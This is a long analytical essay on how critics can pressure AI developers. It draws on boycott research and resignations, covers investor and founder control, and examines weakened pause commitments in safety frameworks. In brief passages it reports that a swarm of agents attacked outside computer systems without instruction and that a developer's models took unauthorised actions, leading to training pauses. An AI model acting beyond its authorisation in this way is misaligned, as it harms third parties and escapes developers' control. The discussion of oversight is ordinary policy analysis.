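A company under attack can also respond without conceding anything. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) searched six national newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found 221. For each company, they counted the press releases that advertised good works, such as disaster relief or support for schools, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after. They then matched each company with one that faced no boycott but had a similar size, reputation and number of earlier announcements.

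The boycotted companies issued an average of 2.42 such press releases before the boycott and 3.37 after it. Among the matched companies, the average fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of these press releases. McDonnell and King report that companies in the top third of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies issued them at a 30% higher rate than companies in the middle third.

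This last figure is the main evidence that reputable companies respond most, but it is less reliable than it looks. The coefficient in the study's regression table implies a difference of only about 9% between neighbouring tiers, with a wide margin of error. The difference also disappeared among companies that already advertised their good works often. A company that had issued six such press releases in the six months before the boycott had about a 30% chance of issuing at least four more afterwards, whatever its rank. Among companies that had issued more than six, the most admired were the least likely to issue at least four more. The authors think these companies believed their earlier efforts protected them. A developer that constantly publishes safety research might believe the same.

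No company mentioned the boycott in the press releases that followed it. In Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, McDonnell said the companies' charitable work was not necessarily in the area the activists were protesting about, though she thought activists would still welcome it. But she and King counted what companies announced, and their count would have been the same whether or not a company changed the disputed practice.

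A substantive response changes the practice that critics object to, while a symbolic one mainly changes how the company looks. Suppose critics ask a developer to delay a model until outsiders have tested it, and the developer instead announces a grant for safety research. The grant may be useful, but the developer still releases the model without outside testing, and the release is as risky as before. Critics who count this as a success will overrate companies that are good at publicity, and may keep pressing them while neglecting quieter ones that could be made to change.

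Some companies do change under pressure. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, found that companies pressed by environmentally minded investors cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. They did this by investing in pollution control, and they responded to the investors' specific demands. The investment hurt their financial performance, but they did not cut production, which makes this an encouraging precedent for critics who worry about displacement.

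### How repeated pressure changes a company

A symbolic step can also have practical effects later. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and counted the boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues each one faced. The more of these challenges a company faced in one year, the more likely it was to publish its first social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject in the next. The researchers regard both steps as defensive, but argue that a report gives outsiders information they can use against the company, and that a committee makes particular directors answerable for the company's conduct.

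The researchers tested whether adopting a report or a committee made companies more open to activists by looking at how each company treated later shareholder proposals. A company can agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, for permission to leave it off the ballot. The researchers scored these responses from −1 for a company that challenged every proposal to 1 for a company that agreed to them all. They matched 121 cases in which a company adopted a report or a committee with 121 similar companies that had not. A year later, the adopters' scores had risen by 0.232 relative to the others, and after four years the difference was still 0.212.

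Most of that difference arose because the companies without a new report or committee became more hostile. Their scores fell by about 0.15, while the adopters' scores rose by less than 0.1. The researchers found no matching improvement in outside ratings of the adopters' social responsibility. They left open whether the reports and committees lead to better conduct, and warned that activists who work closely with such committees might soften their demands. The study therefore shows that pressure can keep a company willing to negotiate, which is of some use to the next group of critics, but it doesn't show that the company becomes safer or fairer.

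Nike went further than most companies. For years it answered complaints about sweatshops by pointing out that it didn't own the factories. Then students protested at more than 40 universities that had contracts with it. In 1999 Nike adopted a code of conduct for its factories, and over the next five years it audited them more than 600 times. It published its first social responsibility report in 2001 and also set up a board committee. Companies can become more responsive under pressure, so a developer's past refusals are only weak evidence that pressing it is a waste of time, although Nike's critics kept at it for decades.

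### Companies that improve before anyone attacks them

Some companies improve because they fear becoming the next target. Because of this anticipatory self-regulation, a list of campaigns and concessions will miss part of what activists achieve. In the model in Baron's *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016), a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns, because more companies act in advance to avoid one. Activists expect to gain more from "soft" companies, which are more vulnerable, so these companies have to do more to keep activists away. Some of them find this too expensive and accept the risk of a campaign. Radical activists choose harder targets than moderate activists do.

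Amer and Bonardi looked for this kind of improvement in their British data. Using environmental scores from 2001 to 2011 and a consumer group's records of activist attacks, they measured how a company's score changed after activists attacked another company in its industry, controlling for attacks on the company itself. Companies in the middle third of their industry improved by 5.8 points out of 100 two years after an attack on a peer (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 9.7). Companies in the top and bottom thirds showed no clear response.

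The paper explains this by arguing that becoming greener can protect a company's reputation but can also make it a more attractive target. The least green companies gain little protection, because nobody believes a sudden conversion. The greenest already have most of the protection they can get, and further improvement would draw still more attention to them. The protection outweighs the extra attention only for companies in the middle. Starbucks' managers had a related fear that other activists might see the company as an easy target if it gave in to Global Exchange.

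The evidence is weaker for the bottom third than for the top. The bottom third included only 50 companies, and the data are consistent with an improvement of as much as five points. Amer and Bonardi also couldn't tell whether companies fixed the practice that activists had attacked or improved something else. But the result is direct evidence of spillover, and peers improved regardless of the size or environmental record of the company under attack. In these data, activists didn't have to attack a leader to influence the rest of the industry, though attacking one may get them more publicity.

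### What carries over to AI developers

The clearest difference is the number of companies. If the nine developers in the AI Safety Index were divided in the same way, the top third would be Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the middle third Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba, and the bottom third xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If the British pattern held, an attack on any of the nine would mainly lead to improvements at Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba. But an average over dozens of companies is weak evidence about three, especially when two of them are Chinese companies that Western activists can't easily reach. Each company is also more conspicuous in a group of nine, so the fear of being the next target may be stronger.

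AI developers also change their products faster than these companies responded to pressure. The British companies took two years to improve, and Nike took much longer. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in two years, so a response that slow could come too late for the models that prompted the criticism. Companies may also have become harder to embarrass since these studies. In an interview with Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King suggested that, with so many campaigns now under way, a company might do better to wait for news coverage to fade.

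Much of the research concerns companies that shoppers know by name, but some AI developers, including Anthropic, depend heavily on sales to other businesses. A consumer boycott would barely reduce that income. Baron writes that when a company was too expensive to target or had little to fear from a campaign, activists in other industries pressed its suppliers and distributors, often with success. Campaigners for cage-free eggs, whom some AI campaigners take as a model, likewise pressed the businesses that buy eggs. Critics of an AI developer could do the same with the banks, hospitals and software companies that use its models.

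Control by a founder weakens other forms of pressure. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI have little reason to fear a shareholder revolt, and a board committee can do little if the founder ignores it. But activists never relied mainly on winning votes. McDonnell and colleagues note that only four of 1,181 social proposals put to the 250 largest American companies between 2006 and 2014 won a majority. When proposals worked, they did so by drawing attention to a problem. That attention could still influence a founder who cares about the company's reputation, and such a founder could change its practices faster than any committee.

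The hardest difference to overcome is that buyers can't yet see the harm these critics fear most. When the Earth Island Institute attacked Heinz's StarKist tuna in the 1980s, it could tell shoppers that the company's fishing killed dolphins. Critics of AI companies have to point to forecasts and test results instead, and a customer whose chatbot works well has seen nothing to confirm them. It is also harder to tell whether a developer has improved. Researchers can measure a factory's toxic releases, but they mostly judge AI developers by what those companies publish, where a symbolic response is easiest. Critics who want to know whether their pressure has worked would do better to ask for changes that outsiders can test, such as an increase in what an attacker has to spend to break a model's safeguards.

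## What makes an AI developer respond to criticism

Critics can change how a company trains its models only by influencing people who control the training or people the company depends on, such as researchers, large customers or regulators. Developers depend on these people to different degrees, so the same criticism may change one company's conduct and have no effect on another's.

An AI developer may respond to criticism symbolically, by replying to its critics or publishing a new document, while it goes on training and releasing models as before. On June 5, 2026, Anthropic published a paper calling on the leading developers to slow down together. Four days later, according to The Next Web, it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. The paper may have won some support for common rules, but it evidently didn't delay that model.

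A company can also change without answering, so judging it only by its replies can miss this. xAI didn't reply when CNN asked in February 2026 about the departure of two of its founders, but by then it had stopped its chatbot Grok from making nonconsensual sexual images of women and children. Grok had made such images for weeks, causing worldwide outrage.

### Employees who can leave

Critics give worried employees arguments, and an audience if they speak out. Those employees can complain, refuse work or resign, and managers have reason to listen because competitors are eager to hire good researchers.

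A public letter of July 2026, which called for tools to slow automated AI development, gives some idea of where such employees work. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on July 28 in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of 1,134 people, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, so at most 18 worked at xAI. Anthropic's number is high for a company that had only a little over 5,000 employees by November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than resigning, and this letter didn't ask any single company to slow down alone.

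The companies disclose too little about their safety teams to compare their sizes properly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late November the company had moved dozens more technical staff to safety and security and was moving over 100 others, including several senior leaders. OpenAI reportedly disbanded its "mission alignment" team in February, a move in the opposite direction, at least on paper. xAI may have no real safety team.

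When an employee resigns in protest, the company often replies but does nothing more. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February with a warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Raising concerns while still employed can look risky. OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow pornographic content in ChatGPT, though the company said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

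### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The most widely noticed resignation came in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

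Two senior colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, said that more senior employees were more worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men were still at Anthropic when they wrote this, so even employees who accept most of what the critics say may not leave.

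Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That made it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to talk up Anthropic's value, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. The warning was therefore not about a specific practice that Anthropic could correct, so outsiders had no specific change to look for.

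On September 12, a few days after Coxon's departure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). He also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access much like an employee's who check whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same in a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026).

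Both companies acted on the promise. Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reported in November that it had agreements covering four organisations.

No public evidence shows that Coxon caused the September announcement, though he may have sped it up or made it harder to weaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two other reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. Anthropic had also paused some training before Coxon resigned, after its own models took unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Nolan described the pauses at both companies as partly a response to rising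 concern among employees, including the July letter.

On November 30, Anthropic announced the change that came closest to Coxon's concerns. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Eleven days earlier, Coxon had spoken to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful successors. Anthropic instead promised to try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

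Anthropic was under pressure from several sources by then. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay. The company did change what it trains, but the protesters didn't get their ban, and nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed to the change.

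*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new models, which is easy to mistake for a pause in development. A company that only holds back releases can keep training more powerful models and using them internally, which is what people who fear recursive self-improvement want to prevent.

### Recruits

A developer may care more about the researchers it hopes to hire than about those who have left. Critics can hurt its reputation with candidates by giving them a reason to turn down an offer. If enough candidates mention that reason, managers may fix the problem.

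In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims to have influenced his competitors through recruiting. Many of the people Anthropic hired had joined because of some responsible practice, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was why. After a few candidates had done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in the practice. If he is right, recruiting is one way responsible practices spread between developers.

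Amodei has an interest in believing this, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. He was more specific at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that the other companies had followed Anthropic's safety framework with their own within a few months. But most of the published frameworks came after the promises made in Seoul, so governments deserve some of the credit.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but suspects it can mislead. A candidate may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and a competitor may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Mowshowitz also points out that a leading company draws its rivals towards better practices but also into a faster race for superintelligence.

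Critics have tried to pressure Anthropic through recruiting. On November 18, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include people who fear extinction, but also a co-founder of xAI and other technology executives, so Anthropic's managers could attribute some of the hostility to rivalry.

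Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. A company of 5,000 people needs that community less, and former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Critics' influence through recruiting may therefore weaken at the company where it has been strongest. At xAI, critics may have almost no such influence, because the people who care most about safety are unlikely to apply.

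### Customers and consumers

Critics who want to reach business customers have to show that a model is dangerous to the business itself. Purchasing and security staff might then demand better safeguards or buy from another developer. This approach works best for risks such as stolen data or an agent that breaks into the wrong computer, and poorly for biological weapons or loss of control, because nearly all of that harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

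Customers can also want less caution, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons. A developer that depends on business contracts has to listen to customers who want less caution as well as those who want more.

The same dispute produced the clearest sign that consumers can reward a refusal. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* cites an Axios report that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the following days. But Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment that same month, so people who downloaded the app to support its stand on weapons were rewarding a company that had just weakened its promise most relevant to catastrophe. Consumers will probably respond to issues like surveillance long before they respond to a revised safety framework, because surveillance makes an easier news story.

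Apple and Google could go further and remove an app from their stores. That would hurt a developer that sells a chatbot to the public, but it would do little to one whose customers reach its models through their own software. Google's motives would also be suspect, because it would be removing a competitor to its own chatbot, Gemini.

### Investors and owners

Critics can warn investors that lawsuits, bans or a disaster may cost them money. Investors can then sell their shares, refuse to provide more money or, if they have the votes, replace the board. A stock market listing is a good time for such warnings, because American law requires the company to tell buyers about its risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports. Investors still put in $81 billion, more than in any earlier public offering.

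Shareholders who want changes at Anthropic can't force them. Fortune explained why in its October 2026 article on the filing, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can each give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do, and still keep that vote. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

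Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, predicted that a listed Anthropic would answer to its shareholders first, but their lack of votes gives reason to doubt this. The structure shields the founders equally from shareholders who want more caution and those who want more profit. Investors still have some influence, because they can make it expensive for the company to raise money and because a falling share price makes employees poorer. But the law professor Ann Lipton, whom Tangermann quotes, says the trust and the founders hold the real power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute doubts even the trust's power, because it has no authority over day-to-day decisions.

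Control is even more concentrated at two other developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of them at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, together hold a majority of its votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has appointed the board since the company's restructuring in 2025. At all five developers, someone else could therefore veto what a campaign persuaded ordinary shareholders to support.

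Investors may also be less hostile to caution than executives think. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, ABC News reported. We can't infer the reason from one day's trading. Some buyers may have liked the caution, and others may have been acting on rumours from the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### Officials and courts

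Only officials can compel a company that ignores everyone else, and critics can bring them evidence, draft laws and proof that voters care. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But passing a bill is much harder than announcing one, and the companies can lobby against it.

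Governments can get commitments from AI developers without passing a law. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. SpaceX owns xAI, so officials had obtained a voluntary promise that critics had been seeking from xAI.

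That weakness also troubles Dave Karpf, who asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without such backing can still tell the public what they find, but then their effect depends on the other channels.

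People who have suffered harm can go to court instead. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A court can award damages for an incident that has already happened, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that critics only predict.

### What the leaders believe

Where a few people hold the votes, their beliefs may matter more than any outside threat. Critics can offer them evidence and arguments, and Amodei's change of mind suggests that evidence about what AI models can do is persuasive. In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too primitive to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The swarm attack by OpenAI's agents had made him fear that a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within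 six to twelve months.

But a leader can believe all this and keep building. Amodei still rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and because he thinks developers can make it safe. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he wants a pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Both men think the danger is grave, but they disagree about how long it would take to remove. Another warning of extinction is therefore unlikely to change Amodei's mind, though evidence that alignment will take longer than he expects might.

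A leader's public views also don't predict how carefully the company behaves. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) adds Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, to the proposal's supporters. Musk supports it even though xAI has a poor record in outside assessments.

| Developer | Signatories of the July 2026 letter | Who controls the votes | Main source of income | Leaders' public position on risk |
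|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Seven founders; a trust elects most of the board | Businesses | Slow down, with binding rules, but don't pause |
| OpenAI | 330 | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Consumers and businesses | Altman supports slowing down |
| Google DeepMind | 191, from all of Google | Alphabet's founders | Alphabet's advertising | Hassabis supports slowing down |
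| Meta | 62 | Zuckerberg | Advertising | Zuckerberg has brushed off existential risk |
| xAI | At most 18 | Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX's other businesses and investors | Musk supports slowing down |

Critics have the most ways to influence Anthropic, followed by OpenAI. Google DeepMind has many worried employees, but its parent company could lose every Gemini subscriber and still survive on advertising revenue. At Meta and xAI, critics have few allies on the staff and little influence over the company's income, so they are left with applying pressure through governments and each company's founder.

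### Why one company accepts some demands and refuses others

Anthropic was more responsive on some issues than others in late 2026. It agreed to embedded evaluators at once and on its own. It also accepted a six-week delay, which Amodei called substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, but Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. The company refused to pause, and Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing.

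Cost explains much of this pattern, as it does in other industries. Working with evaluators doesn't stop Anthropic from training, but a longer wait might, so Anthropic asks for a wait that would bind every developer. A pause would also conflict with what Amodei believes about China and the benefits of AI, so outside pressure would have to overcome those beliefs as well as the cost.

Who has to agree also depends on the demand. A safety team can often add a test or publish its results with a manager's approval, but only top leaders can delay a model the whole company is waiting to sell. That may be why a developer can seem both responsive and stubborn in the same month. OpenAI paused some training while it investigated its agents' attacks, but it told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, Nolan reported.

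A fair comparison between companies therefore has to look at how they respond to the same demand. xAI's owner has agreed to set up a safety team, and Anthropic has refused to stop building more powerful models. This doesn't show that xAI listens better, because setting up a safety team requires only a few salaries, while stopping would mean falling behind competitors.

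## Holding safety-branded developers to their own promises

Critics who ask a developer to keep a promise are in a stronger position than critics who ask for something new, because the developer has already agreed to the demand. Suppose Google has promised to publish a safety report with each new model. If a report is missing, Google can hardly tell critics that it is unnecessary or that they don't understand the technology. Anyone can check whether the report has appeared, and a journalist can write about its absence without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. This approach suits critics with little money, and a broken promise is safer for worried employees to complain about than the company's whole direction.

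Many safety promises are much harder to check than a publication date. A company may promise to release a model only if its safeguards are adequate, but its executives usually decide what counts as adequate. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make the kind of structured claims about risk that outsiders could clearly prove or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies also write their own frameworks and can rewrite them. If a company does so, critics can accuse it of retreating, but that is a weaker charge than breaking its word.

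### The retreat from pause commitments

Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. When it revised the policy in October 2024, Anthropic described the promise as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

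The promise seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior at least once. The third safety level dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest skills and resources. Anthropic (2026) says it met this level by developing better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It put the safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic was judging its own policy, but Claude's safeguards held in a later test by FAR.AI, which suggests that the work had a practical effect.

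Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026 and ended the unconditional promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

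Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, which did not establish whether the risk was high or low. It had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers grew, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

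The point about impossible safeguards is persuasive. A company that promises to pause until it has safeguards that can't be built has promised to stop permanently, and if it doesn't intend to stop, it should say so. The argument from competition is weaker, because Anthropic gave up its promise before the situation that would have justified doing so. It describes a world in which one developer pauses while careless ones move ahead and set the pace, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

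An appendix sets out Anthropic's remaining promises, which depend on its competitors. The stronger promises apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
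- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

None of this requires a pause when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that people worried about displacement have in mind. Each promise also depends on good evidence about other companies, and because Anthropic judges that evidence, any doubt works in its favour.

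The promises in the appendix also affect whom critics should press. A single careless competitor at the same level releases Anthropic from the second promise, so critics who want to rely on it would first have to get every careless competitor at that level to improve. Under the third promise, pressure on one developer could spill over to another. If critics persuade OpenAI to adopt a cheap and effective safeguard, Anthropic has said it will try to match it.

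Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including its central promises, if other developers did not make similar ones. But some critics say its employees had assured them that the policy was binding. The objections did not bring the old promise back, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still had the appendix on competitors.

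Later that year Anthropic paused some training and delayed the start of its next model, although it was no longer bound by an unconditional promise. So a weaker promise doesn't always make a company less cautious. But if Anthropic had kept training, critics could no longer have accused it of breaking its word.

OpenAI made its promise conditional ten months before Anthropic did. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it could keep developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower on a scale that ended in "critical", and could deploy it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it replaced these limits with a requirement for sufficient safeguards, and added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed,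 announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes.

OpenAI's clause is easier for critics to monitor than Anthropic's appendix, because a competitor has to release something first and OpenAI then has to admit that it is lowering its requirements. But the clause also lets the least careful developer with a high-risk model influence OpenAI's standard, so even critics who care mainly about what OpenAI does have a reason to press a company like xAI.

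Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or otherwise keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In February 2025 it recast some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It argued that certain safeguards do society little good unless everyone with equally capable models uses them. This is convincing for protection against theft, since a thief can steal from whichever company has the worst security, but less so for measures that stop a developer from losing control of its own model, because those reduce the danger even if nobody else takes them. The Future of Life Institute wants Google DeepMind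 to reverse the change, and says it is still unclear who inside the company could halt a release against executives' wishes.

Meta's pledge to pause depended on other companies' models from the start. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. A model that helps a weapon-maker no more than one already on the market doesn't meet that test, on the reasoning that it adds no new danger. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless counts Meta among the four companies that have weakened or voided their pause pledges, though it gives Meta some credit for provisions on loss of control.

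Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who served on the institute's panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the frameworks, in which the companies mostly reserve the right to go ahead when others already have. But if each developer may lower its standard because another has, one reckless release could lead several companies to loosen their rules at once.

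### Two disputes over missing reports

In spring 2025, critics accused Google and OpenAI of failing to publish safety information about particular models. These disputes were about promises much easier to keep than a promise to pause.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and in 2024 it had signed the Seoul commitments. Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, although the public could already use it. It published a short card in mid-April. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the card sparse and said outsiders could not tell from it whether Google was keeping its commitments. That August, 60 British parliamentarians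 signed an open letter, organised by the protest group PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them.

By then Google had published more. In June, when the model became generally available, its technical report included results from the dangerous-capability tests in Google's safety framework. In November, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro and published a model card and a separate report on the new model's dangerous-capability tests. The dispute may have encouraged this, but so may new European rules that had begun to apply in August.

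OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Adler replied that system cards were the industry's main way of describing a company's safety testing, though he acknowledged that publishing them was voluntary. A month later OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT and opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for GPT-4.1 and other models. This gave critics some of the information they wanted, but OpenAI still did not publish a system card for the model.

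Both companies defended themselves by reading their promises narrowly. Google argued that an experimental release didn't yet need a card, and OpenAI argued that a model behind the frontier didn't need one at all. Critics could make this harder by getting companies to say in advance which releases a promise covers. OpenAI had the better excuse, since it already offered more capable models, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's best. But people were using both models before outsiders could read about their safety tests, and publishing a document later couldn't change that.

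### Why a company might promise less

If critics blame only companies that break promises, a company can protect itself by making none. Anthropic faced accusations of betrayal in February 2026 because it had promised a pause, while nobody could accuse DeepSeek of the same because it had never promised one. Mowshowitz reported a related worry that other companies would see no reason to make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

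A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a promise earns a company credit *K* if it keeps the promise and blame *B* if it breaks it, while a company that promises nothing receives blame *S*. If the chance of breaking the promise is *p*, the company does better to make it when

(1 − *p*)*K* − *pB* > −*S*,

which is the same as

*p* < (*K* + *S*)/(*K* + *B*).

The numbers below are invented and have no particular unit.

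| What critics do | *K* | *B* | *S* | The company promises if its chance of breaking the promise is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame only broken promises | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% |
| Give more credit for kept promises | 4 | 8 | 0 | 33% |
| Also blame companies that promise nothing | 2 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Blame silence as heavily as a broken promise | 2 | 8 | 8 | 100% |

In the first row, a company with a one-in-four chance of breaking a promise would rather say nothing, even though it would probably have kept its word. Critics can correct this by blaming companies for silence, but they can also blame silence too heavily. In the last row, a company gains from making any promise it isn't certain to break. Something like this may have happened in Seoul, where refusing to sign would have been conspicuous. Mistral and Zhipu promised frameworks there and had still not published them two years later.

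The calculation also treats the promise as fixed, but a company can make failure less likely by promising something vaguer. Anthropic's new policy partly does this by introducing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals such as unconventional research into security and central records of all critical development work. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade its own progress, so missing a goal would not break a promise. But Anthropic's stated reasons for the change have nothing to do with avoiding blame, and a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to publish goals that it might visibly miss.

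### Replies to the incentive

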